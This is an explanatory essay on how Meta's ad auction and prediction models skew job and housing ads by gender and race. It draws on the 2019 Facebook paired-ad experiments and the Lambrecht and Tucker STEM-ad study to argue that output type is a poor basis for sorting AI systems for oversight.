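# Why output type is a poor proxy for whether an AI system affects people: evidence from ad delivery

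## How an ad reaches a person, and four ways to sort AI systems for oversight

On Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, an advertiser supplies an ad and describes an audience for it. The platform then chooses which members of that audience see the ad, and how often. Researchers call this step ad delivery. Machine-learning models, AI systems that learn patterns from data, carry out most of it.

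Ad delivery is a useful test for ideas about AI oversight, meaning the rules and checks that governments and companies apply to AI systems. People often sort these systems by output type, that is, by whether they produce content, predictions, scores, rankings, recommendations or decisions. This separates programs that write text or draw pictures from programs that score people or make decisions about them, and people usually worry more about the second group. Advertising fits this division badly, because a lawful job ad with nothing in it to put women off can still reach almost only men, even when the employer asked for an audience of both sexes.

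### One job ad, from draft to application

A warehouse company that needs night-shift staff might advertise on Instagram. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), an experimental study of Facebook's ad system, divides this process into two phases, ad creation, which the advertiser controls, and ad delivery, which the platform controls.

Ad creation starts with the creative, the trade's word for an ad's headline, text and images. The output of this step is content, whether the company's recruiter writes the text and takes a photograph or leaves both to software. *Meta improves AI image generation tools for advertisers* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Muse Image, Meta's own image generator for advertisers.

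The recruiter next sets the ad's targeting, which determines who may see it, such as adults within 50 kilometres. Instagram's public explanation of how it chooses ads lists age, location and interests among the available criteria. An advertiser can also upload a list of email addresses, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of people who resemble those on a list. Meta allows fewer criteria for job, housing and credit ads. AI may also be involved in targeting. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* that Meta is extending its assistant for advertisers so that it can generate creative elements, update an ad's targeting and change its budget. Such an assistant produces both content and decisions, which makes it hard to classify by a single output type.

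The recruiter also picks a goal (views, clicks, or a later action such as a completed application) and sets a budget. Most advertisers then let the platform bid for them.

The platform controls the steps that follow. When a person in the chosen audience opens Instagram and scrolls towards an ad space, Meta's system gathers the ads whose audiences include this person. It enters them in an ad auction, which decides which one fills the space. The auction takes a fraction of a second, and a new one runs each time the person could see an ad.

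The auction uses the outputs of several models. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one model works offline, before any ad is being considered. This model turns a person's long history of clicks, views and purchases into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the person's behaviour. It stores the embedding, which no user or advertiser sees. A second, faster model ranks the candidate ads by combining the embedding with fresh signals and the details of each ad.

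Ad delivery centers on an auction, but platforms also make other adjustments. Ali and colleagues mention that platforms may skip an advertiser that has just won an auction for the same person, and may spread an advertiser's budget over the day so that it does not run out early.

If the warehouse ad wins, the person sees it and may click, and may then apply. Meta's models learn from the click and revise their estimates of who will respond to the ad next. The click can also influence later ads, because Meta has begun offering selected advertisers a tool that generates new ads based on what has performed well, according to *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026). If the person applies, the employer may use another AI system to sort CVs.

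| Step | Who acts | Where AI may come in | Output type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | Advertiser | Text and image generators | Content |
| Targeting | Advertiser | Lookalike matching; an assistant that proposes or changes the audience | Prediction, recommendation or decision |
| Auction | Platform | Models that estimate responses and ad quality | Prediction, score and ranking |
| Delivery of the winning ad | Platform | Software that acts on the auction result | Decision |
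| Click | The person | None needed, but models learn from the click | None |
| Application | The person, then the employer | CV-sorting software | Score or ranking |

### The auction rule

The highest bid does not always win. Meta states publicly that three factors determine an ad's "total value" for a given person, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that combines them:

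total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to produce that result, such as by clicking. The quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational. The platform shows the ad with the highest total value.

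Meta's engineers sometimes write the rule more briefly. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write it as the sum of an "advertiser bid" and a "quality bid". Their advertiser bid is the value to the advertiser of showing the ad once. This matches the longer formula if the advertiser bid is the product of that formula's first two terms. For example, if a click is worth $10 and has a 2% chance of happening, showing the ad once is worth 20 cents.

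Suppose the warehouse bids 10 for a click and its ad has a quality score of 0.02. The platform predicts an action rate of 0.02 for men and 0.01 for women. One rival ad, for running shoes, is worth 0.15 for men and women alike.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bid × estimated action rate | 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 |
| Total value, with quality score added | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Rival ad | 0.15 | 0.15 |
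| Winner | Job ad | Running shoes |

The predictions for men and women differed only by a factor of two, but because of the auction, every man saw the job ad and no woman did.

This happens because an auction has a threshold. The job ad beats this rival whenever the predicted action rate exceeds (0.15 − 0.02) ÷ 10, or 0.013, no matter by how much. If the platform had predicted 0.014 for men and 0.012 for women, the totals would have been 0.16 and 0.14, and still only men would have seen the ad. The employer can lower the threshold by bidding more. In the original example, raising the bid from 10 to 14 brings the total for women to 0.16, so the ad reaches both groups, but at a higher price to the employer.

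In real auctions, rivals come and go and predictions differ from one woman to the next. This variation usually reduces the skew towards men without removing it. If the best rival is worth 0.15 in half the auctions and 0.10 in the other half, and the original bid and predictions stay the same, the job ad wins every auction for a man's attention and half of those for a woman's. With equal numbers of auctions for each sex, two-thirds of its showings go to men.

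The formula has no term for sex. The difference enters through the prediction, which uses many inputs. Meta (2025), an account of the company's main advertising model, lists age, location and a representation of the creative among them. A Facebook explainer quoted in Social Media Today also lists the ad's content among the factors its models use to estimate a person's response. So the photograph that the recruiter chose, or that an image generator made, can change who sees the ad before anyone has reacted to it.

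An accurate prediction produces the same all-or-nothing outcome as a mistaken one. Perhaps men in the area really do click on warehouse ads twice as often as women. But a forecast of clicks, accurate or not, contains no information about who could do the job well.

According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's machine learning controls all three values in the formula, including the bid, and advertisers such as the recruiter cannot see them.

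### Neutral ads, skewed audiences

An ad's content and its targeting can each be neutral before delivery begins, and an ad can have one without the other. Content is neutral if the words and pictures are lawful and don't explicitly exclude anyone. Targeting is neutral if the advertiser's settings neither favour nor exclude a demographic group. Ali and colleagues recount that in 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, placed housing ads on Facebook while excluding users by "ethnic affinity". The fault lay in the targeting, and an ad's wording would not reveal it. After lawsuits, Facebook stopped American advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code.

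These restrictions cover only the advertiser's choices. The warehouse ad in the worked example has neutral content and targeting, but it still reaches no women. Real campaigns have come close to this. Ali and colleagues ran job ads with identical targeting, and some of their lumber-industry ads reached an audience that was 90% male, while their supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% female.

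Such a result is called skew, a difference between the demographic make-up of the people who saw an ad and that of a stated comparison audience. The comparison audience has to be stated because the size of the skew depends on it. Timmaraju and colleagues use the eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's targeting. They add up the absolute differences in each group's share and halve the total. The result is the fraction of showings that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. If the warehouse ad's eligible audience is half men and half women and every showing goes to a man, the skew is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.5. If seven in ten eligible people were men, the same delivery would have a skew of 0.3.

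Exposure means whether, and how often, a person sees an ad. It can be measured by impressions, the number of times an ad appeared, or by reach, the number of different people who saw it. The choice matters because an ad that 100 men see once and 50 women see twice has equal impressions among men and women but reaches twice as many men. Ali and colleagues measured reach, while Timmaraju and colleagues measured impressions.

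A court needs more than a measurement of skew to find discrimination. European law uses the term indirect discrimination for a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The closest term in US law is disparate impact. Neither requires intent, so both matter for a system that nobody designed to exclude women. But a judge with a skew figure of 0.5 still has to ask whether the law covers the platform, whether missing an ad counts as a disadvantage, and whether the platform has a good enough reason for delivering ads as it does.

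### Four sorting rules

A regulator with limited staff cannot examine every AI system with equal care, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones to examine closely.

One way to sort AI systems for oversight is by output type. A tool that drafts job ads would then belong with other content generators, and a tool that scores applicants out of 100 with other scoring systems.

Oversight could sort systems by function, the task a system is intended to perform. Software for placing job ads would then be grouped with CV-sorting software because both serve recruitment, although one fills ad spaces and the other produces a ranked list. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses a similar concept called "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of its online guide to the Act, bases the definition on what the provider states in instructions, sales materials and technical documents.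 A system's purpose in this sense can differ from its internal objective. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of an office assistant whose objective is to answer questions accurately and whose purpose is to help a particular department with its work. For an ad-ranking model, the objective might be to predict clicks accurately and the purpose to place ads. It is harder to say whether that purpose includes placing *job* ads, since the same model may also place ads for shoes.

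The third option is to sort systems by downstream effect, meaning what happens to people after somebody uses the output. A regulator might compare the share of women among those eligible to see the warehouse ad with the share among those who saw it, and step in when the gap passes a limit. The rule has to specify the stage at which to measure, such as exposure, application or hiring, because the gap can differ between stages. For example, men and women may see an ad in equal numbers but apply in unequal numbers.

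The last way to sort systems is by pipeline position, which is where a component stands in the chain of steps between the first input and the person affected. Under this rule, the component that picks the winning ad would face stricter checks than the image generator several steps earlier, because no further choice stands between its output and the person's screen. But components early in the chain can also affect people. Meta's stored summaries of user behaviour, for example, feed into the ranking of every later ad. Ali and colleagues also point to earlier research in which components that were each fair in isolation produced an unfair result when combined. An inspector who checks each position separately can therefore approve every component and miss the problem.

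A regulator can combine these rules. It might use function to choose which systems to examine and downstream effect to judge them.

### What makes a proxy poor

A proxy is something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe, which here is whether a system affects people's chances of getting a job, a home or a loan. One can usually identify output type from a product description, before anyone has used the product and without data about people. This is an advantage, and any rival rule has to justify the extra work it requires.

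In the warehouse example, output type is a poor proxy because it misses a system that affects people and catches one that barely does. The image generator falls in the group that attracts less worry because it produces only a picture, but that picture feeds the prediction that determines who sees the job ad. The model that predicts clicks on running-shoe ads falls in the other group because it makes predictions about individuals, but a person who sees a different shoe ad loses almost nothing. When the same model is used for the job ad, its output is still a number between 0 and 1, although the ad now offers a job instead of shoes.

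How well output type predicts whether an AI system affects people depends on the proportion of systems of each type that do. If three in ten content systems and three in ten scoring systems affected people's access to jobs, knowing a system's output type would not help a regulator predict whether it did. If the figures were one in ten and eight in ten, output type would be a decent first filter with some serious gaps. Studies of advertising cannot supply these proportions for AI in general, but they can show how such a filter misses a system that affects people, in this case one that delivers ads to billions.

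Output type also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Working back from the screen through Meta's pipeline, the output is first an ad (content), then the choice of that ad (a decision), then an ordering of candidates (a ranking), then a total value (a score), then an estimated action rate (a prediction). A company could accurately describe the whole system by any of these. Names do not help much either. Meta calls its main advertising model the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, but describes it as making predictions and passing what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models, which serve the ads.

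The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts risk mainly by use, and its high-risk examples include CV-sorting software. The Act's definition of an AI system does refer to "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", but that list helps settle what counts as AI, not how risky a system is. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat the definition as a matter of the law's scope. Judging a system by its output type is more common in everyday talk, where people treat "generative AI" and "predictive AI" as separate technologies with different kinds of danger.

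It also sometimes makes sense for a law to consider the form of an AI system's output. One of the Act's bans, which takes effect in December 2026, covers AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The harm begins with the image itself, so a rule about what a system generates is appropriate. By contrast, a regulator examining the warehouse ad's text and photograph would find nothing to object to.

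## The 2019 Facebook experiments: same targeting, different audiences

The warehouse example relies on the assumption that a platform's predictions can differ enough between men and women to change who sees a job ad. In early 2019, researchers suspected that this happened on Facebook, but nobody outside the company had shown it. When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook that March over discrimination in housing ads, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery systems played any part. Ali and colleagues, from two American universities and the advocacy group Upturn, published such evidence soon afterwards.

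The 2019 study is the founding experiment on ad delivery, and later audits have largely copied its design. Sweeney had earlier found, in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), that searches for names given mostly to Black babies brought up ads hinting at an arrest record more often than searches for names given mostly to white babies. She could not, however, separate Google's part in this from the advertiser's.

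The experiments tested Facebook's ad system as it worked at the time. Advertisers received a "relevance score" from 1 to 10 for each ad, and Facebook told them that a higher score made delivery cheaper. The auction already used the three factors in Meta's current formula, but Facebook called one of them, the quality score, "ad quality and relevance", meaning how interesting or useful a given user would find the ad.

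### Two ads and one difference

A single ad's audience reveals little about the platform. If 60% of the people who see a job ad are men, more men than women may have been on Facebook that afternoon, or other advertisers may have been paying more to reach women. Either could happen even if Facebook's software did not use the ad's content.

Ali and colleagues got around this by running ads in groups. The ads in a group ran at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and differed in one deliberate respect, so anything that affected them all equally dropped out of the comparison. If one ad's audience is 60% men and the other's is 40%, the 20-point gap has to come from the difference between the two ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, call this method, the paired-ad audit, the only known way for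 an outsider to isolate the delivery algorithm's role from market forces and timing.

The researchers compared each ad's audience with the audience of another ad that had the same settings, so they did not need to know how many men were eligible or online. They claimed skew only when the two ads reached different mixes of people, never because one audience was uneven.

The researchers had no access to Facebook's software or data and bought ads as any customer would. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which received millions of impressions. To build audiences without choosing people by any trait, they uploaded 20 lists of a million randomly generated North American phone numbers each. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. Because the lists did not overlap, copies of the same ad could run at the same time without bidding against each other. The researchers also repeated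 some experiments with all American adults as the audience.

Most ads had a budget of $20 a day and ran for about six hours, and the usual goal was link clicks. Every two minutes, the researchers collected Facebook's figures on how many different men and women each ad had reached. Facebook took gender from users' own profiles. It listed up to 1% of each audience as "uncategorized", and the researchers excluded them.

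A gap between two audiences can also arise by chance, particularly when the audiences are small. To check, the researchers calculated

Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the audiences, and p is the share of men in both together. They counted a difference as real if Z was at least 2.576, a value that chance alone would exceed, in one direction or the other, about once in a hundred comparisons. Suppose one ad reaches 43% men and the other 39%. With 1,000 people in each audience, Z is about 1.8, which is too low. With 3,000 in each, it is about 3.1, and the same four-point gap counts.

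### Inferring race from location

Facebook tells advertisers the gender, age and location of the people an ad reached, but not their race, so the team worked out race from location using public voter records from North Carolina. These records list each registered voter's name, address and race, and often a phone number. They covered about 7.6 million people, 93% of whom had described themselves as Black or white.

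Facebook reports location by media market, a group of counties that receive the same television and radio stations. The researchers divided the state's largest media markets into two regions. They then built audiences in which every white person came from one region and every Black person from the other.

| Audience | Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | Charlotte, Greensboro and two markets named for Greenville |
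|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |
| C | 900,002 white voters | 892,097 Black voters |

If an ad ran with audience A and Facebook reported showing it to someone in Raleigh, that person was almost certainly white. About 10% of deliveries went to people outside both regions, perhaps because they had moved or were travelling, and the researchers could not assign a race to them. This share was about the same whatever the ad was for, so it is unlikely to explain a difference between ads.

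Audience B helps keep regional differences from being mistaken for racial ones. Suppose people around Raleigh are more interested in an ad than people around Charlotte, whatever their race, and make up 60% of those who see it. The ad's viewers would then seem to be 60% white with audience A and 40% white with audience B, although race had nothing to do with it. Running the ad once with each audience and averaging the results gives 50%, so the effect of the regional preference cancels out. Audience C is larger but has no reversed version, so it lacks this protection.

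Imana and colleagues point out that the method needs voter records that list race, which only a few American states publish. It was still useful five years later, when Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied it to college ads in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*.

### The budget and the picture

In the first experiment, the team ran the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, and changed only the budget. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the audience was all American adults, and −0.73 with the lists of random phone numbers. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them.

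The words, picture and targeting were identical in every run, so an inspector could not have told from the ad which audience it would reach.

The team then kept the budget fixed and changed the ad. It ran one ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, both targeted at adults of any gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men on average, and over 80% in some runs. The cosmetics ad's audience was over 90% women.

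To find out which part of each ad affected who saw it, the researchers reduced the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads to a link and a blank image. The bodybuilding ad's audience was then 48% male and the cosmetics ad's 40%, so the address of the linked website may have had a small effect. Restoring the text and headline changed little. When the researchers restored the picture, the bodybuilding ad's audience became 91% male and the cosmetics ad's 5% male.

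The researchers also swapped the pictures in the two ads. An ad with cosmetics text and a bodybuilding picture reached men and women in roughly equal numbers, and an ad with bodybuilding text and a cosmetics picture still went mainly to women. The picture therefore had the strongest influence, but the text had some effect when it conflicted with the picture.

The audiences were already skewed in the earliest figures, before many people could have responded. This suggests that the skew did not come from Facebook showing each ad to a mixed group, noticing who clicked, and then looking for more people like them. In another test, the researchers ran the two original ads for six hours and 32 minutes and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour the audiences had almost completely switched. Men and women clicked at about the same rates as before, so a change in their behaviour could not explain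 the switch.

### Pictures that people could not see

If clicks did not cause the skew, Facebook's software might be analyzing the picture itself. Ali and colleagues tested this with images that conveyed different information to people than to software.

Many image files can store a transparency value for each pixel. The team took five pictures it expected to appeal to men and five it expected to appeal to women, and made a copy of each that was at least 98% transparent. On a white background, the copies look like empty white squares, but software that ignores the transparency values can still read the whole picture.

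The researchers could not use completely transparent copies of the images because Facebook's upload system treated them all as the same image and refused the duplicates. They also could not set clicks as the ads' goal, because Facebook then automatically raised the contrast and made the pictures visible again. They chose the "Reach" goal instead, which did not trigger this adjustment. They first aimed some of the ads at themselves and confirmed that they saw only white squares.

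The researchers then ran 25 ads at once with the same headline, text and link. Ten had visible pictures, ten had the nearly transparent copies, and five had truly blank images. When the ads targeted the phone-number audiences, just over 43% of the people who saw the masculine pictures were men, compared with 39% for the feminine pictures, and the blank ads fell in between. When the ads targeted all American adults, the gap widened to 58% versus 44%. The transparent copies had the same effect as the originals, as far as the researchers could measure. In the larger audience, the difference between the masculine and feminine transparent copies was statistically significant (Z > 10).

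The transparent copies all looked like white squares, so people who saw them had no basis for reacting differently to them. The researchers concluded that Facebook was automatically classifying the images from their hidden pixels and using the classifications to steer ads.

This rules out reactions to these particular ads as the cause. Reactions to earlier ads may still have mattered, because a system can learn from years of clicks that men respond to a certain kind of picture and apply that pattern to a new picture before anyone has seen it. The test also doesn't show how the classifier worked or what categories it used, which may not have included anything like "masculine".

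All ten transparent versions would have looked identical to a regulator comparing them side by side, yet they reached different audiences because a model had used the images to make a prediction.

### Job ads

Up to this point, the team had deliberately experimented mostly with ads that had no legal significance. It ran only the job and housing ads it needed to check whether the same effects appeared there.

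Ali and colleagues also advertised three lists of the year's best albums to audience C. The audience reached was 45% white for the general top-30 list, 80% white for the country list and 13% white for the hip-hop list. They accept that this could be relevance prediction working as intended, if Black and white listeners differ in their tastes. Job ads are different because someone who never sees one may lose a chance of work.

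The team wrote ads for eleven occupations, from janitor and taxi driver to lawyer and artificial intelligence developer. Each occupation had its own text, headline and link to a page of real vacancies. The team made five versions of each ad with different stock photographs, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All 55 ads targeted audience C and ran for 24 hours with the same bidding strategy.

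The audience for the lumber ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for the taxi ads was 75% Black. The five janitor ads together reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. The researchers compared every occupation with every other, and most of the differences remained statistically significant after they tightened the threshold from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000 to account for the number of comparisons.

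Men made up about 90% of the audience for the lumber job ads and 15% for the supermarket cashier ads. Different prices for men and women cannot explain this gap, because the ads competed with the same advertisers for the same people at the same time. If the delivery system had ignored content, the two audiences would have been similar, though perhaps not evenly split.

Every version of the lumber ad reached a mostly white and mostly male audience, including the one that pictured a Black woman. An employer who tried to widen the audience by changing the photograph might therefore have failed, even though pictures had a strong effect in the bodybuilding and cosmetics test. The ads for different occupations differed in text, headline, picture and link all at once, so the job results cannot show which of these had the largest effect.

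### Housing ads

The housing ads offered homes to buy or to rent, presented as either cheap or luxurious, and linked to real listings in North Carolina. A plain, non-housing ad that linked to Google's home page ran alongside them. Each ad ran for 12 hours and went once to audience A and once to audience B, so that regional tastes could not be mistaken for racial skew.

Men and women saw these ads in similar proportions, but the racial makeup of the audience varied between ads. The audience was about 27% white for luxury rentals and about 49% white for cheap houses for sale. The share of Black users ranged from 51% to over 72%.

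The luxury rental ad and the plain ad both reached audiences that were about 72% Black, although the uploaded lists were half Black and half white. Black voters on the lists may have been more likely to have matching Facebook accounts, or may have been online more while the ads ran. Reporting the 72% figure without this comparison could wrongly suggest that Facebook steered luxury rentals towards Black users. Compared with the plain ad, the unusual result was for cheap houses for sale, which reached a larger share of white users.

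Older accounts of the study give more extreme figures. The Intercept, an American news site, reported in April 2019 that the audience for some housing ads was over 85% white, and for others over 65% Black. Those figures come from the first version of the paper. The version published that November replaced them with the narrower range.

### Limits of the evidence

The figures for lumber, supermarkets and taxis are the most extreme of a small set. Fifty-five ads that ran for one day in one state are enough to show that such skew occurs, but not how common it is. Ali and colleagues note that other companies' lumber ads might not go mainly to white men, as theirs did. A follow-up by members of the team, *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), used a different kind of audience, which Facebook had generated from a roughly gender-balanced group of users. The skew appeared again but was milder,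 with supermarket job ads reaching an audience that was 72% women and ads for jobs in AI reaching one that was 66% men.

The job ads provide weaker evidence about race than about gender. They ran only with audience C, in which all the white voters lived in one region and all the Black voters in the other. If taxi work appealed more to people around Charlotte than to people around Raleigh, that regional difference would have looked like a preference for Black users. The housing results do not have this problem, and neither do the gender results, because Facebook reported gender directly.

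The job and housing ads also aimed for clicks, which gives the platform a reason to favour likely clickers. Employers who ask for views instead might get a more even audience. However, the transparent-image ads aimed for reach, and their audiences still differed by 14 percentage points among American adults, so changing the goal does not necessarily remove the effect. The study did not test the job ads with both goals.

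The targeting in these experiments was neutral, but the ads often relied on stereotypes. The team picked bodybuilding, cosmetics, country music and hip-hop because it expected them to appeal to different groups. The job ads had neutral content but may not have appealed equally to everyone. Men may be more interested in lumber work, or more of them may have done it before. A separate test is needed to determine whether the skew exceeds what such differences would justify, and *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) later attempted one for qualifications.

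The study measured only who saw the ads. It has no data on who applied or who got a job. If 900 men and 100 women see a lumber ad and 1% of each group applies, the company receives applications from nine men and one woman. If 3% of the women apply instead, it receives applications from nine men and three women. The company may also recruit through a job centre or by word of mouth, where Facebook has no influence. Exposure therefore limits who can apply through the ad, but it does not determine who gets hired.

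It is still hard for people to notice that they weren't shown an ad. Anyone can buy a men's magazine to see what jobs it advertises, but a Facebook user has no comparable way to look up the ads that the system didn't show her. The employer may also be unaware that its ad didn't reach her.

Since the 2019 experiments, Meta has built a system that corrects delivery for some kinds of ads, but skew has persisted in others. When Imana and colleagues ran ads for hair products, golf, colleges, insurance and finance without this correction, the gap by race between the estimated eligible audience and the people who saw the ad was more than 10% in all 18 tests. The gaps by gender were much smaller, under 5% in 15 of 18 tests. Skew has also appeared on Google, where a state government's campaign reached men disproportionately, according to *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026).

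### Facebook's response

In its statement to The Intercept, Facebook did not dispute the findings. It said that it stood "against discrimination in any form", had made important changes to its targeting tools, had been "looking at our ad delivery system", and was exploring further changes.

The changes Facebook had already made could not have prevented these results, because the researchers had not used targeting to favour or exclude anyone by race or gender. Ali and colleagues argue that limits on targeting could even increase the influence of delivery, because an advertiser that cannot narrow its audience leaves the platform a larger pool to choose from. Their results fit this argument, since the transparent pictures shifted delivery more among all American adults than among the smaller phone-number audiences.

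The findings also weakened a defence that Facebook had used in court. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives US internet companies broad immunity for material supplied by others. Facebook had argued that this covered its ad business because advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call this misleading because Facebook itself plays a large part in choosing who sees each ad. A company can lose the immunity if it "materially contributes" to illegal conduct, but in 2019 courts had yet to consider whether ad delivery could count as a material contribution.

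The study reached Congress that October, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the House Financial Services Committee. Its chair, Maxine Waters, referred in her opening statement to the discriminatory effect of Facebook's delivery algorithms. Alan Mislove, who co-wrote the study, had briefed members beforehand. According to Northeastern University's *Advertisers might not know it, but Facebook's ad delivery service still discriminates* (2019), Mislove did not think Facebook was trying to discriminate, but thought an algorithm built to maximize engagement would discriminate anyway.

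## Science-career ads and a government campaign: how prices decide who sees an ad

In the original warehouse example, only men saw the job ad because the platform predicted that women were less likely to click on it. The 2019 Facebook experiments suggest that predictions like this steer real job ads. But even when the predictions for men and women are identical, an auction can produce an all-male audience if other advertisers pay more to reach women.

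### Equal predictions, unequal prices

Suppose the warehouse still bids 10 for a click and its ad still has a quality score of 0.02, but the platform now predicts an action rate of 0.02 for everyone. The strongest competing ad is the running-shoe ad for men, worth 0.15, and a cosmetics ad for women, worth 0.25.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bid × estimated action rate | 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 |
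| Total value, with quality score added | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Best rival ad | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Winner | Job ad | Cosmetics |

The job ad has the same value for everyone who could see it, and women miss it only because of how much a cosmetics company will pay to reach them. If the warehouse raises its bid to 15, the job ad's total becomes 15 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.32, and it wins both auctions.

Reaching women this way is expensive. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) reports that Google and Facebook use variants of the second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what it needed to beat the runner-up. Here a click from a man costs (0.15 − 0.02) ÷ 0.02, or 6.50, and a click from a woman costs 11.50. A budget of 900 buys either 138 clicks from men or 100 clicks split evenly between the sexes. Software that maximises clicks per dollar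 will therefore favour men, which is probably what Ali and colleagues saw with their smallest budgets.

Researchers call this effect competitive spillover. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes it from optimization for relevance, in which the platform looks for the people most likely to respond, and notes that either can skew an ad's audience without the advertiser intending it.

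### A science-careers ad in 191 countries

The best-known evidence of competitive spillover comes from a field test that the marketing scholars Lambrecht and Tucker ran on Facebook in 2016 and reported in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019). They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad read "Information about STEM careers" and had a picture representing the different fields. It ran in 191 countries, with a separate campaign for each, and targeted all men and women over 18.

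The website offered at most $0.20 per click and paused each country's campaign at the end of the day its audience passed 5,000 people. In 29 countries, most of them wealthy, the ad had not reached that many people after a week, so the website raised its bid there to as much as $0.60.

The ad appeared 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, a difference of 28%. Women who saw it tended to see it more often than men did, so these figures may understate how many women missed it.

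| Age | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Extra showings to men | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
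| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men in every age group. The average click rates were 0.167% for women and 0.131% for men. In a separate survey, 152 Americans looked at the ad and rated how likely they would be to click on it, and men's and women's ratings were about the same. A lack of interest among women therefore probably doesn't explain why fewer of them saw the ad.

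There was also no shortage of women to show the ad to. Women made up 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide. In the United States, Facebook's planning tool estimated that an advertiser could reach 33 million women with an interest in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether Facebook's software had learned local prejudice, for example from earlier campaigns in countries where few women have careers. They compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, schooling and legal equality, as well as national income. None of these was significantly related to the gap between the numbers of men and women the ad reached. This test is weaker than the others. The equality index covered only 42 countries, and the researchers grouped countries without data with those below the median. When they counted impressions instead of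 people, two measures became significant but in opposite directions, with a larger gap where more women worked and a smaller one where more women had secondary schooling.

The remaining explanation was price. Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers, by country, age and sex. The average suggestion was 45 cents, and Facebook recommended bidding about 5 cents more on average for women than for men. The premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44, at 10 to 12 cents. This only roughly matches the pattern in exposure, because women aged 45 to 54 also saw far fewer ads than men of that age, even though their estimated premium was only about 3 cents.

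The website paid almost the same price for a click from a man as from a woman, about 12 cents. This is consistent with the price explanation because the website set one maximum bid for everyone. It would have lost the auctions in which reaching a woman cost more than that bid, and the average price paid doesn't include lost auctions.

Showing ads to women may cost more because women buy more. Lambrecht and Tucker used data from an online retailer of household and fashion goods that ran identical ads separately to men and women. Women who clicked were more likely than men who clicked to add something to their cart, so a click from a woman was worth more to the retailer. Tucker says in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the same problem would affect ads for housing, insurance or any other product.

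In smaller American tests on other services, the ad was also shown more often to men than to women. On Google's display ad network, men received 51% of impressions and women 36%, with the rest going to people of unknown sex. Men also received more impressions on Twitter. On Instagram, women received only about one impression in seven, but they also clicked less often than men, so price may not be the only cause.

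Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence about price "suggestive rather than conclusive". They tested a single ad and could not see rival bids or Facebook's predictions. Women's higher click rate covers only the women who saw the ad, so Facebook's software may still have underestimated the interest of women in general. The auction itself could even have caused the higher click rate. If women cost more to reach, the ad would be shown only to the women with the highest predicted action rates, who would be likely to click more often than the average woman.

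The test still shows that an employer cannot assume its ad is reaching enough women just because the women who see it respond well. Reading the platform's code might not help either. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that an inspector would probably have found software designed to keep advertisers' costs down, which sounds harmless to anyone who does not know that it costs more to show ads to women.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

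In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed mathematically that this problem extends beyond one auction or one pair of prices. They studied systems built from components that are each fair when used alone. In their main example, a website has space for one ad, and an employer competes for it with a seller of household goods.

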